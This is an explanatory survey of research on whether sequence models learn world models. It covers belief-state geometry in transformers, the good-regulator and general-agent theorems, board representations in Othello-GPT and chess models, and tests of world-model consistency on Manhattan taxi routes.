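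The example shows that the best prediction can depend on following a proof, but it doesn't rule out other ways of predicting well. A proof names only a few points, so a heuristic that picks the one mentioned most recently would often be right. Such tokens also have little effect on the average loss. If one token in 10,000 were like this, and following the argument reduced the loss on each by 5 bits, the average loss would fall by only 0.0005 bits. A model could therefore come very close to the lowest possible average loss and still be unable to follow a proof.

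### Belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) call Sutskever's intuition natural but not formal. They formalize it using computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

The theory treats the source of the text as a hidden Markov model, a machine with a set of internal states. At each step, the machine emits a token and moves to a new state according to fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but never the states. To predict well, the observer has to learn how the machine works and then, for each new sequence, work out which state the machine is probably in. The belief state is the set of probabilities the observer assigns to the possible states.

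For each token $x$, let $T^{(x)}$ be a table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the old belief is $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, the new belief after seeing $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

This formula applies Bayes' rule once per token. Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

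Shai and colleagues' simplest example is the zero-one-random process, which repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random bit. In state $S_0$ the machine emits 0 and moves to $S_1$. In $S_1$ it emits 1 and moves to $S_R$. In $S_R$ it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and returns to $S_0$. With the states in the order $S_0, S_1, S_R$, the table for the token 1 is

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

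An observer who starts in the middle of a sequence gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first token is 1. Multiplying $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ by the table gives $(\tfrac16, 0, \tfrac13)$, and dividing by the sum, 1/2, gives the new belief, $(\tfrac13, 0, \tfrac23)$. The machine either emitted its fixed 1 and is now in $S_R$, or emitted a random 1 and is now in $S_0$. $S_0$ always emits 0 and $S_R$ emits 0 half the time, so the observer should give 0 a probability of $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac23$ for the next token.

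| Tokens seen | Belief in $S_0$, $S_1$, $S_R$ | Probability that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, probability that the one after is also 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three rows of the table give the same next-token prediction but reflect different beliefs, which can matter one step later. If 1, 0 is followed by another 0, the token after that must be 1, but if 0, 1 is followed by 0, the token after that must be 0. A predictor that carried forward only its latest next-token probabilities would lose this information. Shai and colleagues use this to explain why training on the next token alone could lead a network to represent something about the whole future.

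Tracking the state also greatly improves compression. Zeros and ones are equally common, so a predictor that knows only their frequencies needs 1 bit per token. One that counts token pairs needs about 0.92 bits. A predictor that knows the machine becomes certain of its state after at most three tokens. From then on, it needs 1 bit for each random token and none for the others, an average of 0.33 bits per token.

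But a table of every three-token context would predict just as well here, because three tokens are always enough to determine the state. The process helps explain belief states, but it can't be used to test whether a network has them. Shai and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments on processes where no fixed number of recent tokens is always enough.

The theory also narrows Sutskever's claim, because a predictor needs only the part of the "underlying reality" that affects some future token. Infinitely many different machines can produce the same distribution of text, and no amount of prediction can distinguish between them.

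### A fractal in the residual stream

The first main experiment used Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens, in which each state tends to persist and to emit its own token. An observer's belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each token has its own rule for moving the point. Applying these three rules repeatedly produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller, distorted copies of itself.

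Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of these tokens. They used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional residual stream where each input's position matched the correct belief. They found one in the final layer, and the positions formed the predicted fractal.

Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so they ran several controls. The fractal became clearer gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't produce it. A regression fitted on 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle.

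These controls leave one simpler explanation, which is that the fractal could be little more than a record of the output the network was about to produce. In Mess3, different beliefs also give different next-token probabilities, and distances between the network's internal states matched distances between those probabilities too. The fractal therefore might not be emergent in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense.

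The second experiment tests this with the random-random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. No two tokens are correlated, so counting token pairs doesn't help predict the next token. An ideal observer moves among 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's internal representations of these states. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in those measurements ($R^2 = 0.95$), while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%, which shows that the network distinguished situations even when its immediate output didn't require it to.

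The regression recovered this network's beliefs only from all the layers together, not from the final layer or any other single layer. This makes sense because the final layer needs only the information for predicting the next token.

Rick Goldstein has since set a transformer's parameters by hand so that it solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Optimal prediction therefore doesn't require the linear representation that Shai and colleagues found, and their discovery that gradient descent produced one is a separate result. Shai and colleagues also measured the activations without testing how the network updates its beliefs, so they showed that the beliefs can be read from the activations but not whether the network computes with them.

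### How attention approximates the update

Bayesian updating processes a sequence one token at a time, computing each belief from the previous one, whereas an attention layer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this difference.

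They found two different fractals. The one at the end of the network matched the correct beliefs. The one between the attention and the feed-forward unit did not, and they explained its shape with a simplified form of belief updating:

$$r_d = \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\bigr].$$

$\pi$ is the belief before any tokens arrive. Each term in brackets is the change that the token $z_s$ at position $s$ would make to the belief about the current state $S_d$ if it were the only token the observer had seen. Adding these changes ignores how tokens affect one another's meaning, but attention can compute the sum in a single step.

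The trained parameters fit this account. Each of the three tokens contributed a vector that pointed towards one corner of a triangle. The weight on a token depended almost entirely on how far back it was. In one network, the weight was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, which is also the rate at which the influence of the process's past state decays. The feed-forward unit then turned the rough weighted sum of these vectors into something close to the correct belief.

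This result is better evidence of a mechanism than the original fractal, because Piotrowski and colleagues could derive the attention weights and the vectors from the theory and check them against the network. It also shows that a theory of ideal prediction is not enough to describe a real model, because the intermediate fractal comes from how attention works and an ideal observer would not need it.

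### Many hidden variables at once

Ordinary text depends on many hidden variables, including its topic, speaker, tone and grammatical structure. An exact belief about all of them together would need a probability for every combination. Five variables with three values each have 243 combinations, so a model would have to track 242 independent numbers. If the variables are independent given the tokens, the model can track each one separately, using two numbers for each, or ten in total.

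In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent several processes jointly or separately. They ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data indicated that a token had parts. By the end of training, about ten dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, while a joint representation would have needed 135. Each process had its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

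They then linked the processes so that tracking them separately would lose information. The networks still learned the separate representation early in training, and added dimensions only later to recover the lost accuracy. This tendency comes from the training process, since optimal prediction would have favoured the joint representation from the start. It is encouraging for the search for readable structure in large models, but it also means that they may represent the world as more separable than it is.

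### Looking for beliefs in ordinary text

These experiments all used artificial languages with known rules. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) hid a known variable in something closer to English. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The program arranged these directions in a ring. At each token, it kept the current direction with 95% probability and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on the documents alone.

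A linear probe on the new model recovered the belief about the current direction with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's top prediction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up and 12.5% for chance.

A control model was trained on text that used the same eight directions, but the program that produced the text jumped between them at random instead of moving around the ring. The control still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the original documents. Most of the belief therefore comes from learning how each direction affects the wording, and only the remaining 0.08 of $R^2$ seems to come from learning which direction tends to follow which. The two models did equally well before the first change of direction in a document, where learning the order doesn't help.

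The model's average activations for the eight directions formed a ring, but a model that only remembered the last few tokens would produce the same ring, since the previous direction is always a neighbour. To remove this effect, Jerpelea used only the tokens before the first change of direction. The ring then disappeared from the two main dimensions of variation, but a more specific search found it elsewhere. Of all 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, the true order fitted best, and it accounted for 38% of the variation. The true order did not stand out in the control models.

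In a model trained on real text, nobody knows what the hidden variables are. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched one layer of Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about a hidden variable would. Levinson found 13 candidate groups and compared them with three random groups of features.

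A triangle can appear without representing a belief if several features happen to cover different parts of the same range. Levinson therefore checked whether position in the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of samples, and none of the random groups did. In the other main test, a causal one, Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation matched that corner's description.

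One candidate passed the predictive test and had the highest score on the causal test. Its corners seemed to correspond to the third, first and second person ("she", "I" and "you"). However, its causal score was 0.42, while one of the random groups scored 0.36. The judge could hardly recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. The candidate also beat the best single feature only near the corners, where the model would be almost certain, and not in the middle, where a mixture of possibilities should matter most. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary, and they are best treated as a reason for further study.

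There is also a theoretical reason to expect next-token training to produce something like a model of what generated the text. *I Predict Therefore I Am*, a 2026 conference paper, assumes that discrete hidden concepts generate the text. It proves that, under certain further conditions, next-token training leads to representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities, up to a linear transformation. Experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek models supported the result. How much the result explains depends on how well ordinary language fits the assumption.

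### Real models are not optimal predictors

The argument from belief states describes a predictor with the lowest possible loss, which no real model achieves. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) followed 16 small transformers through 10 million steps of training on Mess3. As their predictions improved, a probe could recover the correct beliefs more accurately, and both improvements roughly followed a power law. This correlation doesn't prove that better beliefs caused the better predictions.

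Farrugia-Roberts then trained one network for 100 million steps. Its representation approached the correct beliefs, then moved slightly away from them and began to level off. A finite transformer can't express the exact Bayesian answer, so training may settle on a nearby representation that the network can express. The difference was small here, but it could be much larger in a language model, which has vastly more to represent.

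The counting argument also doesn't apply to experiments this small. With three tokens, there are only 19,683 possible nine-token contexts, and the networks had about 142,000 parameters, enough in principle to store an answer for each. The evidence against a lookup table here is the orderly arrangement of the networks' internal states.

A more basic objection is that the theorem which inspired Shai and colleagues applies to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward a single summary of everything before it. That summary must contain whatever the network needs to predict later tokens, because the network has no other access to the past. Shai and colleagues only hypothesize that the same conclusion holds for transformers. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that it may fail because attention lets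 a transformer look back at any earlier token, so it doesn't have to keep a running summary.

In the zero-one-random process, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after both 1, 0 and 0, 1. A transformer could predict this without distinguishing the two cases, then look back at both tokens when the third arrives. Its predictions would be perfect, even though it would have no belief state after the second token. The random-random-XOR network did distinguish such cases, but only because training happened to produce that result.

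Teoh and colleagues propose an extra training objective that removes this freedom. Besides predicting the next token, the transformer must make its next internal state predictable from its current state and the next token. They prove that if it does both perfectly, its state must be a belief state, because the state is enough to compute the distribution over the next token and, once that token is known, the next state, and so on to the end of the text. In their experiments, the extra objective produced more compact representations and better planning than ordinary training.

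Shortcut solutions have been compared to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets accurately but implied that the Moon came twice as close to Earth at some times as at others. Ptolemy did have a model, but it was wrong about the Moon's distance, which his observations of positions didn't test. Similarly, a language model could achieve low loss with a collection of shortcuts that predict well on text like the training data but fail elsewhere. Researchers have found trained models that do this.

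*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that a theory of the ideal predictor, such as the belief-state account, doesn't predict what a model will do on sequences withheld from training. The study's experiment showed that small transformers did use a shared mechanism across contexts to add up the evidence for a hidden cause, which the theory alone could not establish.

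### The good-regulator theorem

People sometimes cite an older result about control to support the claim that prediction requires a world model. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to a system's states to keep the outcome as constant as possible. They defined the best regulator as the one that minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

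A regulator isn't optimal if it sometimes responds to the same state with different actions that lead to different outcomes, because it could make the outcomes less varied by always choosing the action that leads to the more common one. All the actions that an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Using more than one of them has no benefit, so the simplest optimal regulator takes exactly one action in each state.

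In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator counts as a model of a system if it assigns one action to each of the system's states. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above it would therefore qualify as a model of the room. If the same action is best in every state, a device that always takes that action qualifies too. Conant and Ashby allow that other regulators can be equally successful without being models, and object only that these are unnecessarily complex.

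In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. He also objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, so it never has to infer that state. He then describes conditions under which a regulator must store a Bayesian belief about the state. The regulator must make optimal decisions, and it must receive some information early and some later. Its storage must be limited enough that it keeps only as much of the early information as it needs. Depending on the later information, it must face enough different problems that any two different beliefs would require different decisions in at least one of them.

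Language fits the last condition well, since how a text continues can depend on almost any fact about what came before. But a transformer doesn't meet the storage condition, because it keeps its vectors for all the earlier tokens in its window. Teoh and colleagues identified the same gap in the argument from belief states.

A newer version of the theorem has a more modest conclusion. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) proves that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. The proof doesn't show that this interpretation is the only one or the most useful one.

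### What competent agents reveal

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove something stronger about agents, which are systems that choose actions to achieve goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Their agent can pursue any goal made up of a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Given only the agent's choices, they show how to estimate each probability $P$ with an error of at most

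$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, and 0.0075 if it can handle 10,001.

The method is to infer an agent's model of its environment from its choices. For example, a robot might face a sticky door that opens on 70% of pulls. An experimenter offers the robot two goals for its next ten pulls, to open the door at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times, and it has to commit to one with its first action. The chance of at most 6 openings is 35%, and the chance of at most 7 is 62%, so an optimal robot chooses "more than $r$" when $r$ is 6 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 7. From that switch, the experimenter can work out that the door opens on between 65% and 74% of pulls, without examining the robot's internals.

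Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

They also prove that an agent whose goals all depend on the very next state need not reveal anything about these probabilities. This result applies to agents that output a single action, so it doesn't show that next-token predictors, which also look only one step ahead, can do without a world model. A predictor outputs probabilities, and if its tokens were the complete states of the world, accurate predictions would already be a world model by this definition. With text, the states are hidden, and the original theorem doesn't cover this case because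 it assumes that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose at random, though the estimates are less accurate in the random case.

These theorems become relevant when people use a language model as an agent. If the model reliably achieves long sequences of goals in some environment, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct how that environment works. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove only that this information exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The proof also does not restrict how the agent is organised internally. A hypothetical table listing the right action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem as well as any planner, much as Blockhead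 would pass a test of conversation.

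## Do models trained on game moves represent the board?

Since the theorems about competent agents don't establish how an agent works inside, researchers have to look for a world model in the network itself. This is difficult with ordinary text because nobody knows the hidden state behind it. In a board game, the state is the position on the board, and a short program can work it out exactly from the list of moves. Researchers can train a network on the moves alone and then check whether its activations represent the board.

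### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. Two black and two white discs start in the centre. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can flip many times, so the colour of a square depends on later moves as well as on who played there.

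Li and colleagues gave each of the 60 playable squares in Othello its own token. The tokens didn't indicate which squares were neighbours, or that there was a board at all. The researchers generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move. Because the moves were random, the model could learn the rules from them but no strategy.

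In games withheld from training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues also trained a copy on 20 million games that never opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This copy's error rate was 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so it can't have been reproducing memorized games.

Next they fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. A probe with one hidden layer was wrong on 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% on an untrained network.

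To test whether the model used this board to predict moves, the researchers edited it. Letters name the rows and numbers the columns, and the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black, and White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. Suppose an experimenter then changes D5 back to white, but only in the model's activations. If the model's predictions depend on its internal board, it should stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. No legal game reaches this altered board, because every move must flip at least one disc.

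Li and colleagues made each edit by gradient descent, adjusting the activations instead of the parameters until the probe's output matched the new board. They had to repeat the edit at several successive layers. In one example, they changed a disc at one layer, and the next layer changed it back. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that the edits covered only the latest move's activations, so later layers could still use information about the real board from earlier moves.

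The test set contained 1,000 edits that produced boards legal play can reach and 1,000 that produced boards it can't. For each edit, Li and colleagues compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on reachable boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on unreachable ones. The unreachable boards are the stronger evidence because the model couldn't have learned what to predict on them from any game in its training data.

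### Mine and theirs

Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% error rate on an untrained network. This left doubt about whether the trained network represented the board, because a nonlinear probe might have computed part of the board rather than reading it from the network.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the researchers had been asking the probes for the wrong labels. Othello-GPT doesn't represent discs as black or white. It represents them as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Continuing the example above, suppose White answers C5 with E6, which flips E5:

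| Square | Start, Black to move | After C5, White to move | After E6, Black to move |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, mine | black, theirs | black, mine |
| D5 | white, theirs | black, theirs | black, mine |
| E4 | white, theirs | white, mine | white, theirs |
| E5 | black, mine | black, theirs | white, theirs |

The disc on D4 never changes colour, but its label changes with every move. The disc on D5 turns from white to black on the first move, but its label remains "theirs".

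To get from one coding to the other, a probe must also take account of whose turn it is. Let $m$ be $+1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "theirs", and let $t$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The colour is then

$$c = m \times t,$$

with $+1$ for black and $-1$ for white. No linear score $am + bt + k$ can separate the two colours. The two black cases, $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, have scores that add up to $2k$, and so do the two white cases, so black can't come out ahead in both. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is why the nonlinear probes succeeded.

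With the new labels, linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. Editing also became much simpler, because Nanda and colleagues only had to add a single vector for "mine" or "theirs" at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the vector for "empty" erased a disc just as effectively.

The model's coding is arguably more natural because both players follow the same rule. A model that uses "mine" and "theirs" can find the legal moves in the same way on every turn, whereas one that uses black and white would need two versions of the rule. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attended only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attended only to the opponent's. When a probe fails to find a representation of the board, it may have failed because the researcher chose the wrong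 description of the state.

### Structure shared between squares

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. It treats "D4 is mine" and "D4 is empty" as unrelated facts. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, tested whether these directions have common parts. Their probe learns one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each state. It turns the model's activations $h$ into a table $B(h)$ and scores each combination as

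$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B(h)\, f_c.$$

All three states of D4 therefore share one square vector, and "mine" has the same state vector on every square. This probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many parameters as the ordinary linear probe. When the linear probe was compressed to the same size by a generic method, it reached only 85%, so the saving depends on the split into squares and states.

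The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares on the board, counted in rows and columns, accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. The second figure fell to 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, so the positions that occur in Othello and the design of the probe explain some of the match with the board's layout, but not all.

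Edits based on this probe changed the predicted moves almost without error, even when they altered several squares at once. Lee and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's board directions can be broken down into squares and states, which a list of 192 unrelated facts could not be. They don't claim that the model stores squares and states separately.

### Chess from real games

Random Othello games are unusually clean data. Attempts to edit a version of Othello-GPT trained on human games had gone poorly, which suggested that models might develop a usable representation of the board only with huge amounts of artificial data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games, and turned to chess, where many more are available.

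He trained two transformers, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, to predict the transcripts of 16 million games from the website Lichess one character at a time. The larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

Linear probes classified each square as empty or as one of the 12 kinds of piece with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on an untrained network. Karvonen then edited the activations to delete a piece the model was about to move, leaving the transcript unchanged. The share of the model's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from about 41% to 92%. Deleting one pawn also made the model's representation of other pawns less distinct.

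Human games also vary with the skill of the players, a hidden variable that random games lack. A linear probe could distinguish games by weak and strong players with about 90% accuracy, compared with 69% on an untrained network. When Karvonen added a "high skill" vector to the larger model's activations, its win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish rose only from 70% to 72% in normal games, but from 17% to 43% in games that began with 20 random moves. A possible explanation is that random moves look like weak play, so a model trained to predict what comes next continues with weak moves. If so, the model could play better than its ordinary predictions suggested.

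The result also holds across several architectures. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of T5, Mistral and Llama. They found that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models' features were very similar.

### One model, several sets of rules

A language model has to deal with many kinds of text at once, whereas Othello-GPT has only one game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single models on pairs of games, with 20 million sequences from each. One game was always a form of Othello, and most of the pairs combined the classic rules with one of these variants:

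- In NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own. The starting position is also different.
- Iago has the classic rules, but with the tokens for the squares scrambled.

The mixed models predicted moves in both their games almost as well as possible. Chawla and colleagues could edit a model's representation of the board in one game nearly as effectively with probes fitted on the other game as with probes fitted on the same game. This suggests that the model used a shared board representation for both games.

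Iago is the best test of whether the board is tied to particular tokens. Before any rotation, the directions for the classic board and the Iago board had a similarity of about 0.03, the level expected by chance. Rotating one set raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. Chawla and colleagues then ran classic games through the model and applied a single rotation to its activations partway through. When they did this at any layer except the last, the model predicted the corresponding Iago moves almost perfectly, which shows that it had represented the same structure twice, in two orientations.

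NoMidFlip boards are identical to those of the classic game until someone traps three or more discs in a line. Even after that, the moves may remain legal under both sets of rules, so an ideal predictor would have to weigh two possible boards. Chawla and colleagues found that probes on layers 5 to 8 could recover how likely each game was, given the moves so far. This is a belief state about which rules are in force, in the sense used for the hidden Markov models above.

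They also traced how the model uses this information. The feed-forward unit in layer 4 marks the squares on which the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes those marks on. To test this circuit, they took the moves that are legal in only one of the games and measured the classic game's share of the probability on them. This share was normally 0.48. Pushing the circuit one way raised it to 0.68, and pushing it the other way reduced it to 0.01. Doing the same to another layer-5 head had no effect.

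The model didn't always represent both possible boards accurately. Sequences that are legal in both DelFlank and the classic game become extremely rare after about 12 moves. On these sequences, the model represented the classic board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. In effect, it treated them as coming from the likelier game. This barely raises the training loss, but it means the model would handle the rare exceptions badly.

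### What happens after an illegal move

Othello-GPT's training games contained no illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) examined how often the model makes such moves and how they affect its activations in *From States to Dynamics*. They generated 1,000 games by drawing each move from the model's predicted probabilities, and 885 of the games were legal throughout. About 0.2% of the moves were illegal, compared with 0.01% of the model's top predictions, because a random draw sometimes picks an unlikely move.

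They also took legal games and replaced one move with an illegal one. The new move was on an occupied square, trapped nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe on layer 5 could usually distinguish these from legal moves. It would score a random illegal move higher than a random legal one 94% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the model had just predicted which moves would be legal.

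A second detector used no labelled examples of illegal moves. Cao and colleagues measured how far the activations shifted from each move to the next, and found that the shifts tended to be smaller than usual after an illegal move. This detector ranked an illegal move above a legal one 68% of the time, or about 75% with features from the best of eight sparse autoencoders. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily. The study is correlational, so it's unclear whether the model uses this difference.

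### Where the geometry comes from

Board games are too complicated for researchers to calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would need to represent. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) uses a simpler world, in which a walker takes 20 steps on a grid and must finish at a set point. In one version the walker returns to the start, in another it finishes at one of two endpoints, and in a third it must avoid obstacles. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are enough to predict the rest of the walk as well as possible, and predicting only the next step requires less information.

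The researchers trained small transformers on the first eight moves. Immediately after attention, the activations represented the full position and time. The attention head gives all the moves so far roughly equal weight. It represents left and right as opposite vectors, and does the same for up and down. After the moves right, right and up, the average is two-thirds of a step right and one-third of a step up, which is the walker's position divided by the number of moves. The model represents the number of moves separately.

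This map was nearly the same in networks trained on different versions of the walk, with similarities of 0.95 to 0.97 between the best-trained ones. The feed-forward unit then turned the map into next-step probabilities for each network's version, and the networks became much less alike. In the version with obstacles, three positions have identical next-step probabilities but different futures, and the map still represented them separately. So the geometry reflected what matters for the whole future before the feed-forward unit, and what matters for the next move after it.

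The geometry depended on the architecture as well as the data. Sixty recurrent networks predicted equally well, and probes could find the walker's position in them too, but it was mixed with other information instead of laid out separately. Both kinds of network had to track that position to predict well.

### Learned, emergent and causal

These models are all small and were trained on closed worlds. Othello-GPT has about 25 million parameters. Every game it trained on obeyed the rules, and the contents of the 64 squares and whose turn it is are all that matters for the next move. Ordinary language has no such complete description, and its writers make mistakes, leave things out and disagree. Games are therefore a favourable case for finding a world model, and finding one there doesn't guarantee that a model trained on text will have one.

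Within the game of Othello, Othello-GPT's representation of the board largely meets the three conditions that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set. The model has to learn who owns each disc, because ownership depends on all the flips, but which squares are occupied can be read directly from the move list. The grid walker's map is a weaker case because the walker's position is the sum of its moves, which is a linear function of the input.

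The Othello board is also emergent. Since the training games were random, an ideal predictor gives every legal move the same probability, so its output is effectively a list of legal moves. Late in the game there may be three legal moves and more than fifty discs on the board, and a list of three squares isn't enough to determine the colours of all those discs.

Researchers have to test each model separately to learn whether its internal board representation affects the moves it predicts. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a one-layer Othello model also contained a linearly readable board, but that editing this board didn't change the predicted moves as expected. A model with four layers and one attention head per layer did respond to such edits, much like the full Othello-GPT.

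Even in the full model, the board explains only part of the model's predictions. It contains everything needed to find the legal moves, so the model could use it for every prediction. But Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model often had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Edits to the board still worked in these late positions, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model therefore seems to combine its board with quicker methods that don't need all of it, and later researchers have called what it learned a "bag of heuristics".

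## Are learned world models consistent, or collections of shortcuts?

A model can predict legal next moves almost perfectly without keeping track of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a modified Connect-4, in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

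A position with 10 discs in the first column and one with 900 allow the same next moves, and only a long run of discs in that column would tell them apart. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules, guarantees that for any two states with different possible futures, some sequence of moves distinguishes them. That sequence can be very long, so a test that checks one token at a time can easily miss the difference.

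Vafa and colleagues therefore run two tests on longer sequences. In the compression test, they take two histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. They sample 30 continuations from the model after the first history, then check that the model gives every step a probability above 1% after the second. In the distinction test, they take histories that lead to different states and check whether the model picks out the continuations that are legal after only one of them.

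### Taxi routes through Manhattan

They applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi routes. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as "N, NE, E", on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections. Their scores on the new tests, where 1 is perfect, were much less impressive:

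| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

For the detours, a program replaced some of the model's turns with the legal turn the model had given the lowest probability, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. Replacing one turn in ten was enough to make almost every route fail for the two models trained on shortest routes.

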